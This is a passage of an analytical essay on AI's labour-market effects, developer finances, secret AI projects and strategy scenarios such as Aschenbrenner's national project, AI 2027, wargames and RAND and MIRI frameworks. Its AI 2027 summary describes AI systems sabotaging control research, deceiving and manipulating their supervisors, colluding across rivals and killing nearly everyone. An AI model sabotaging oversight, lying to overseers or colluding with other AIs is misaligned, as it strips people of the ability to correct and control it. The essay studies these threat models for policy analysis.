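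Thompson and colleagues suggest that people will still have jobs, at least for a long time. Audiences watch athletes because they are human, and AI may be too expensive for many other jobs. One study they cite estimated that, for tasks computer vision can already do, employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. At that rate the cost falls a thousandfold in ten years, so the estimate must depend on tasks where automation is now extremely expensive relative to the labour it saves. General-purpose AI that needs no custom-built system would weaken the estimate.

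Another of their examples is less convincing now. In 2025 they cited the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, 16%, as a sign that some abilities might need far more compute. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% on the puzzle test that succeeded ARC-AGI-2.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026; first published in 2025) follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

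Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

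The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer beginners, and it is largest where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is steady or rising where people use AI to help with their own work. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

A 19% gap can appear even if total employment has not fallen. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten who would have gone into exposed occupations take jobs in unexposed ones instead. Employment is then 90 in one group and 110 in the other, a gap of 18%, but the total is still 200. This kind of shift may explain part of the result, since total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2%.

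Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It persists when they exclude technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they allow for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT was released, and national surveys show a smaller gap.

Danish data give more reason for doubt. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and customer support. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, then compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that had not. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours.

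Humlum and Vestergaard found that young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen in Denmark too. However, the decline did not come from the workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, which should have cut back most if AI was replacing beginners directly.

This is stronger evidence about chatbots than about today's AI, because the records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do tasks that take a skilled person a day. The comparison also misses any effect that adopters and non-adopters share. If a firm with AI wins customers from one without it, the firm without AI may be the one that stops hiring. A firm's productivity gains could also offset the jobs it automates. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) try to separate these two effects in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, a study of 41 countries.

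### The evidence from 2026

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) suggests a larger effect, using 34.8 million American job advertisements and data on the use of more than 400 AI models. It measures a company's exposure to agents by how much its share price tends to move with the amount of work that agents do across the economy. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months and 3.2% lower over nine. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent, the six-month difference was 4.7%. The decline was in junior and mid-level jobs, with no significant change for senior ones.

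This fits the payroll data, and AI use in general had no such effect once Tsyvinski controlled for the use of AI agents. But share prices reflect investors' expectations as well as what companies do. Job advertisements also don't directly measure employment, and the usage data cover only about 2% of the world's AI use.

Studies of unemployment disagree:

- Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People are not losing jobs faster, but they take longer to find new ones.
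- The Stanford research institute SIEPR finds almost no difference. Unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.
- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at June to August 2026, when new graduates were seeking work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking did not change the result.

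The studies may disagree partly because they measure exposure differently. Unemployment figures also count a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a shop as employed.

The Yale Budget Lab looks for change across the whole labour market. Its first study found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an update on 14 October 2026 still found no link between AI use and employment or unemployment. This method should detect mass displacement, but it could easily miss a problem that affects only young workers in certain occupations.

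In the largest estimate of missing jobs, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US find that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would imply, a shortfall of about 4.5% (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the shortfall. Comparing employment with its past trend cannot separate their effects from that of AI.

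AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, though how much harder is uncertain. Nothing in the data resembles the flood of cheap digital workers in Bostrom's example.

### Who has received the gains so far

The leading developers' revenues are growing, but they spend most of the money. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, or almost 60 cents for every dollar of revenue. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

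OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

Much of this spending reaches the companies that make chips and run data centres. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia reported a net profit of about $32 billion on revenue of $57 billion. Restrepo expects income to flow to the owners of compute after AGI, but Nvidia makes these profits because chips are scarce and few companies can make good ones.

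Users have probably gained a lot too. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and Fortune put the company's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That is about $42 a year per weekly user. If the average user gets more than $42 worth of help a year, users gain overall, and GDP hardly counts this benefit.

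Danish workers have gained more time than money from chatbots. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and provided tools and training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. But 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other work tasks, and their pay did not rise as a result. A small group changed occupation, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. People who change occupation may differ from others in ambition or ability, so AI may not explain all of the faster growth.

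Shareholders have so far gained mainly through rising valuations, which depend on profits the developers have yet to make. Early investors can sell their shares to later ones, but investors as a group will profit only if the developers eventually charge users more or spend less on compute.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no leading AI company whose profits they could tax. The International Monetary Fund's *Gen-AI* (2024) estimated that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries. AI could help the workers in these jobs or replace them. Poor countries may therefore lose fewer jobs at first, but they also have less work that AI can make more productive.

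A country's losses depend partly on whether its workers serve customers at home or abroad. Suppose a local company employs 1,000 call-centre workers at $8,000 a year each, and the government collects $1.6 million in tax, 20% of their pay. The company then replaces them with an American AI service that costs $3 million a year. It saves $5 million a year, and the government collects $1.25 million by taxing the extra profit at 25%. The government loses some revenue and has to support the laid-off workers, but most of the savings stay in the country.

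Now suppose the same workers answered calls for an American bank, and the bank switches to the AI service. The country loses all $8 million in wages and all the tax on them. The savings go to the bank, and the fees go to the AI company. Countries that depend on selling office services to richer ones are therefore in the most danger.

Governments could respond by sharing the income from AI. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land. Irwin and Brown report that the former presidential adviser Gene Sperling would rather use the money to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Either policy is much easier for the country where the AI companies pay their taxes. Other governments could tax the use of foreign AI, but that would raise its price for their own businesses, and a developer could refuse to serve their countries.

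If a country's companies and ministries came to depend on foreign AI, the state that supplied it could also threaten to cut them off. This would give a leading state power over others even without a military advantage. It could not make that threat while its system remained secret, because nobody abroad would depend on the system yet.

### A hidden system displaces few workers

Bostrom's moderate takeoff scenario includes small groups gaining influence and cheap digital workers entering the labour market in large numbers. A project could hardly supply those workers and stay secret. To replace millions of people, it would have to sell its AI or run a large part of the economy itself, and employers, customers and laid-off staff would then see what the AI could do.

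Until then, most of the workers a hidden system replaces are the developer's own employees. Even if it did the work of 5,000 researchers and engineers, that would be about 0.003% of American employment, far too little to appear in any survey. Stable employment figures are therefore almost no evidence against a hidden takeoff. They suggest that the AI now on sale cannot do most jobs, or that employers have not worked out how to use it.

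A company that keeps its models secret loses the revenue from selling access to them. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, and it pays for much of this by selling such access. The American government could cover the same bill with about 4% of its military budget. A company without such funding would more likely keep its best model secret and sell its second-best, so labour data would reflect only the effects of the second-best model.

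A project could also try to earn money secretly. Trading on financial markets needs few staff and no customers. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, perhaps the most successful secretive trader in history, made about $100 billion in 30 years, according to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). An average year's profits would cover one month of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure. A superintelligent trader might do much better, but very large trades move prices, and brokers and regulators can see who makes them.

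Alternatively, a front company could sell software or consulting that its customers believed people had done. If it charged $100,000 for a year's work that cost $10,000 to do with AI, it would need about 440,000 imaginary employees to make a profit of $40 billion a year. Tax offices and customers would notice long before it reached that size. A few thousand imaginary employees would be much easier to hide, and would bring in several hundred million dollars a year.

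Hidden AI labour could mislead economists as well. If the front company took business from its competitors, jobs would disappear at firms that had not adopted AI. A study like the Danish one would count the front company as a non-adopter too, and might conclude that AI played no part in the job losses.

Workers would face the greatest danger from a sudden release after a long build-up. In Restrepo's model, wages adjust gradually if a shortage of compute limits automation, because AI takes over each task only as enough compute becomes available. If compute is plentiful and only the algorithms are missing, wages for some skills can drop suddenly when the algorithms arrive. A secret project would come close to this second case if it released a finished system when data centres were already plentiful.

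The number of chips would limit how many workers the system could replace. If each chip could do the work of five people, a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could replace 500,000 workers, or about 0.3% of American employment. The world's 20 million or so frontier AI chips could replace 100 million workers, but the project would first have to reveal its system to the chips' owners. Employers would also need time to reorganise. In Denmark, most employers in occupations exposed to AI adopted chatbots within two years without any measurable change in hours or pay.

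Yet employers could cut jobs quickly without laying anyone off. If 2% of an occupation's workers leave each month and nobody replaces them, employment falls by 11% in six months and 22% in a year. Beginners would suffer first, as they already seem to be.

A government that controlled the system would have reason to delay or ration its release, because it could lose an election over mass layoffs. It could present this as protecting jobs, and the delay would also keep the system's abilities hidden from foreign rivals for longer.

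## Written scenarios and strategy games

A government that held back a powerful AI system would also have to decide which allies to tell, how to keep spies out, and whether to keep using the system if its own engineers distrusted it. Growth models and labour statistics cover these decisions separately, if at all. Scenario writers and game designers place them in sequence, so that an early choice limits what everyone can do later.

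Writing a scenario is a good way to find out which decisions come early and how one assumption affects another, but a poor way to estimate probabilities. Adding detail makes a story more convincing even though each new detail makes it less likely to come true as written. If a story has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about a 12% chance of happening. With strategy games, it is hard to tell whether a result reflects the real world or the game's design. If one country wins 30 games out of 40, its position may really be strong, or the designers may have given it too many computer chips.

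### A national AGI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the American government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily. The companies would work with the government more as Boeing does with the Pentagon than as part of the army, perhaps through a joint venture that also includes the owners of the largest data centres. He expects superintelligence to follow by 2030.

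Aschenbrenner bases his forecast partly on how governments have behaved before. In late February 2020 American politicians were still playing down Covid, and a few weeks later Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. Work on the atomic bomb also started slowly. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and in 1941 an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months. Aschenbrenner therefore expects the government to respond late and clumsily, and then to act on an enormous scale. The trigger might be an AI that helps novices make biological weapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories.

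The project would keep its methods and abilities secret but could hardly hide its existence, since Congress would have to approve its funding. Aschenbrenner thinks Congress should know more than it did about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's leading officials. He would bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies. Countries outside the alliance would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up building their own, and the United States would enforce the bargain if necessary. If this worked, the alliance would be close to a singleton.

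In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI. It also proposed multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, mainly claims that a national project will happen whether or not people want one.

There is a good argument that a government takeover of the AI industry is not inevitable. Armies depend on electricity, steel and jet engines, but the United States did not need to take over those industries to keep its military lead. It buys what they make and guards the last few steps, such as the design of a bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of their production the government controls. Whether AI is more like jet engines or nuclear weapons depends on how much an army has to add to a general model to make it useful in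 war. If the model needs secret data and special software, the government can protect those and leave the rest of the industry alone. But if a copied model can break into enemy networks with little help, the model itself needs protecting.

Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations suggests that some models are moving towards the second kind, but the company made that decision itself. A government can also get much of what it wants without a national project, for example by offering security help in exchange for a say in how a company uses its best model. And it may take notice too late, when several companies and a rival state already have similar systems.

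The nearest thing to a national project so far is the Genesis Mission, which Donald Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and use them to train scientific models and AI agents that help with research. Leading AI companies have joined as partners, but the mission is a public programme to speed up science and does not merge the companies or take control of their models.

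Other American policies don't fit Aschenbrenner's forecast. The White House has relied on voluntary safety commitments and promoted AI exports, and when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it stopped using the company's models instead of taking them over. But one condition he expected by 2025 or 2026, AI revenue of more than $100 billion a year, has roughly been met. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $108 billion a year.

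The project he predicts is not due until 2027 or 2028, so its absence today is only weak evidence against his forecast. A forecast that the government will do little until the last moment is hard to check before then.

### Who knows what in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the best-known story of a moderate takeoff, *AI 2027*. They started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and scrapped many drafts before reaching one they found plausible. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In March 2027, OpenBrain has AI that writes code better than any human. By mid-2028, about 15 months later, it has AI far beyond human geniuses in every field.

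Knowledge of the best system spreads unevenly:

| Date in the story | Best system | Who knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 200 OpenBrain employees, 50 American officials and several Chinese spies |
| May 2027 | Agent-3 | The president and his advisers have seen an early version, and one spy is still reporting to Beijing |
| July 2027 | Agent-3 | The public gets a smaller and cheaper version |
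| August 2027 | Agent-3 | Close allies get limited access, and the Americans catch the last spy |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 | A whistleblower tells the *New York Times* |

The Chinese government therefore learns about Agent-2 before most of Congress does. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to the British AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it counts only public release as deployment, so it uses Agent-3 internally without telling the British government.

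In mid-2026 Chinese intelligence has to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model. It expects to get only one chance, because OpenBrain will tighten its security after a theft. Agent-1 makes research on algorithms 50% faster, and Agent-2 makes it three times as fast. If a theft has an 80% chance of success now and a 50% chance later, the expected gain in speed is 40% from stealing Agent-1 and 100% from waiting for Agent-2. On these invented odds, China should wait. A leading project's modest security improvements may therefore only delay a theft, and the thief then gets a better model.

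In the story, China waits, then steals Agent-2 in February 2027. An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network notices the transfer too late to stop it. The US president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. The attacks do little damage because China has already disconnected its main data centre from outside networks.

DeepCent still trails OpenBrain after the theft. By August it is only two months behind, compared with six months a year earlier, but AI now makes OpenBrain's research 25 times as fast. At that speed, two months produce more than four years' worth of ordinary research. In mid-2026, when AI made research one and a half times as fast, six months produced only nine months' worth. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute most of DeepCent's slower pace to its shortage of computing power, which a stolen model cannot fix.

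As the systems improve, fewer people have any say over them. In May the government requires security clearances for everyone working on OpenBrain's models. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their roles, and the company dismisses employees sympathetic to AI safety because it fears they will talk to the press. It can do without them because AI does so much of the work. By June most of the remaining researchers can't usefully contribute. In October, ten people vote on the most important decision.

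### The two endings

In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research that could help humans control it. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind. An Oversight Committee of company executives and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the first ending it votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the people meant to supervise it. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI persuades Beijing of the same about America. The two AIs then arrange a peace treaty that replaces them both with a jointly designed system, which is loyal to neither country and kills nearly everyone in 2030. The United States leads the race throughout, but no state ends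 up dominant.

In the second ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them telling contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds a model whose reasoning people can read. Agent-4 could make research 70 times as fast, but its first replacement makes it only 20 times as fast.

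To protect the American lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The projects of five trailing American companies close, and OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. Eventually, the Chinese government falls, and a world government forms under American control.

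The second ending is the closest *AI 2027* comes to the complete moderate takeoff scenario. It involves an uncomfortable trade-off, because slowing down for safety is feasible only after the government has eliminated every domestic competitor that might have checked OpenBrain. The ending leaves a small group of executives and officials in control of superintelligence. *AI 2027* includes an appendix titled "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation".

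The single changed vote is a storytelling device, but the pressure on the voters comes from earlier decisions. In early 2026 OpenBrain's security team could rarely introduce measures that would slow down research. That helped China steal Agent-2, and the theft helps explain why America is only two months ahead when the committee meets. With a year's lead, the committee could have paused for a few months and kept most of it. The vote also happens only if somebody catches Agent-4, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would.

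### The story's 2026 and the real one

Several of the story's forecasts for 2026 were close. In the story, AI makes algorithmic progress at the leading company 50% faster in early 2026, and by January 2027 the latest version of Agent-1 can double the pace and Agent-2 can triple it. For comparison, METR's October figures imply that AI raised the overall pace of progress at Anthropic from about 1.2 to 2 times its earlier rate.

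The story assumes that about half of all progress comes from better algorithms. If AI speeds up only that half, Anthropic's research on algorithms would have to go about 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI. If algorithms account for all the progress, the figure is about 1.7. Either way, Anthropic is roughly on OpenBrain's schedule, though METR could only guess how much of the acceleration came from AI, and real models still do badly at open-ended research.

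The forecasts about China's resources were good too. The story puts DeepCent six months behind in mid-2026, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average. The story also gives China the equivalent of three million H100 chips by mid-2026, twice as many as a year earlier, which implies a little over two million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 smuggled chips made up a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of about two million.

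The story also predicted trouble for junior software engineers, and American payroll data do show weak hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI.

Its mistakes matter more for the question of secrecy and dominance:

- OpenBrain trains one model with 10^27 operations in 2025 and builds data centres to train the next with 10^28. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26, so a hidden site could copy them more easily than the story implies.
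- OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have been between two weeks and three months apart in early 2026.
- In mid-2026 China begins to nationalise its AI research and merge its best researchers into one group. No such merger is publicly known.
- The Pentagon quietly hires OpenBrain. The real Pentagon fought one of the leading developers in public over what the military could do with its models.

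OpenBrain also keeps Agent-2's abilities from the public, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have published test results for models they had not released. The real companies are more open than OpenBrain, at least for now, and the leader is less far ahead of its rivals. Both differences make it harder for one secret project to gain a large lead.

The story's fairly good forecast for 2026 only modestly supports its account of 2027. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the story, warns that its uncertainty increases substantially after 2026, and there is no track record to check for superhuman AI, which drives everything that follows. At the end of 2025 the group published a new model that put fully automated coding in the early 2030s, several years later than in the story. METR's measurements from autumn 2026 fit the original schedule better than the revised one.

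AI Futures Project has changed its advice less than its forecast dates. Its *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks governments should do to avoid both endings. In this plan, countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They also make sure that each side could destroy the other's computing power. The plan removes the secrecy and the lead that one state would need to take over.

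However, publishing all research could help a cheat. A secret project could read the whole world's research while keeping its own discoveries to itself, as in Kokotajlo's 2019 model. The plan therefore relies on finding hidden chips, because withholding ideas would no longer be a way to hold a cheat back.

### Playing the race

A story written by one person reflects that person's idea of what presidents and executives would do, but in a game, several people make those decisions and can surprise each other. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to build transformative AI. Teams play technology companies and governments, mainly those of the United States and China. They decide which research to pay for, what to do with the results and whom to make agreements with. Some moves, such as spying, are secret. Facilitators then work out the consequences using rules about which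 technologies lead to which others.

In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reviewed what facilitators had learned from 43 games over four years. Races made the simulated world less stable. Teams often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, because theft could erase a team's expensive lead. Unexpected crises could also change a game's course. Companies and their governments often wanted different things. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

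These patterns fit the concerns about theft and broken promises from other kinds of research, but they are not independent evidence for them. The designers wrote rules in which transformative AI is achievable and racing is dangerous, so a game could not have shown otherwise. The findings also come from the facilitators' experience, not from controlled comparisons of different rules. A player may take a risk that a real president, facing an election and possible deaths, would refuse. Running many games with the same players but different takeoff lengths would be more informative, because it would show whether speed alone makes agreements fail.

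*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's Day After AGI exercises, in which participants face a scenario that is both an acute crisis for the United States and a sign of where AI is heading. Someone playing the national security adviser leads a discussion of what the crisis means and how to respond. Unlike players of Intelligence Rising, the participants do not compete against a Chinese team, so the exercises reveal more about gaps in American planning than about how a rival would behave.

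A later report in the same series, *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026), covers 26 games about severe economic disruption from AI. Participants considered what a government would need to get through a period when the economy, public trust in institutions and technical control of AI might all fail at once. Much of their advice is about what to prepare beforehand. Officials can learn from a game that nobody has the authority or a plan to deal with mass layoffs, which is useful to know even if the scenario never happens.

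### Planning for several futures

Other researchers compare strategies without telling a single story. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out four ways the world might govern advanced AI:

- Countries build the means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI, and may then halt its development until they have good reason to think they can continue safely.
- The United States runs a national project to reach superintelligence first and control what everyone else builds.
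- Governments regulate lightly and leave development mostly to companies.
- States keep one another's AI at safe levels by threatening sabotage.

MIRI favours the first and thinks the others carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The second is the moderate takeoff scenario adopted as deliberate policy. MIRI's main objection to it is that the United States would probably lose control of the AI it had built, so winning the race would not help.

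In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, the choice of strategy depends on how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to make it do what people want, both of which are unknown. The paper finds that cooperative development works best if there is plenty of time and the technical problem is fairly easy. Seeking a strategic advantage looks better if time is short or the problem is moderately hard, particularly when other countries seem unlikely to cooperate. People who support a national project may therefore agree with people who support a halt about how states behave, but disagree with them about how hard the technical problem is.

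CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) instead examines how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI develops. In its account, a country with AGI would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence to become dominant, and could fail. The four-year US atomic monopoly fits this view better than Aschenbrenner's expectation that a lead of a few months could be decisive, but that monopoly is a weak guide to a technology that might design its own weapons and factories.

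RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* recommends "Freedom of Action", according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*. This means spending money now so that the United States can still choose between very different strategies later. The country would invest in AI safety and in sharing the benefits of AI, develop ways to monitor advanced AI at home and abroad, modernise the national security agencies, and prepare citizens and companies for crises.

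RAND describes seven strategies the country might eventually choose:

| Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' efforts |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group that includes China, with shared chips and inspections |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, testing and the ability to recover from accidents |
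| Moratorium | Seek a global halt above agreed thresholds that countries can verify |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and stop foreign programmes, by force if necessary |
| Continuity of society | Build scattered, self-sufficient settlements that could survive if everything else failed |
| Acceleration | Trust markets and competition to make AI safe as it improves |

Two of these would put one state above the rest. Under Dominance, the United States would use its lead in AI to gain that position. Under Deterrence, it would stop at the threshold and forbid everyone else to cross it. Enforcing that ban would require great power over other countries, but not superintelligence. A state that could reliably enforce it would already have something close to a decisive strategic advantage, at least over AI development.

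The choice depends on five questions: how close AI is to being too dangerous, whether humans and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether anyone can suppress other countries' programmes, and whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. RAND leaves the last question open. If such an advantage is possible and the United States could keep it, acting alone may make sense. If AI spreads too easily, no country can dictate terms to the world.

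Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy mostly resembles Acceleration and compares it to spending everything on a faster engine and nothing on brakes. Frelinger and Mueller present their resilience strategy, also from RAND, as another way to keep the country's long-term options open. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who disagree about strategy still need many of the same things, including enough stability between rival states for humans to work out how to live with advanced AI.

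The frameworks disagree most sharply about secrecy. Aschenbrenner wants to keep American methods secret to preserve the country's lead. MIRI's proposed halt and RAND's proposed co-development both need inspectors who can see what each country is doing, and the 2040 plan calls for publishing the research. A government can postpone part of this choice by protecting its model weights while it develops inspection methods, since both sides want to prevent theft.

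The United States cannot postpone the choice indefinitely. If it keeps a secret lead in case Dominance proves necessary, China has less reason to trust it with Co-development or a Moratorium. If it opens its laboratories to inspectors, it may lose the lead that Dominance requires. A halt also becomes harder to verify as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls, so a government that waits for better evidence about the other questions may find that restraint is no longer feasible.
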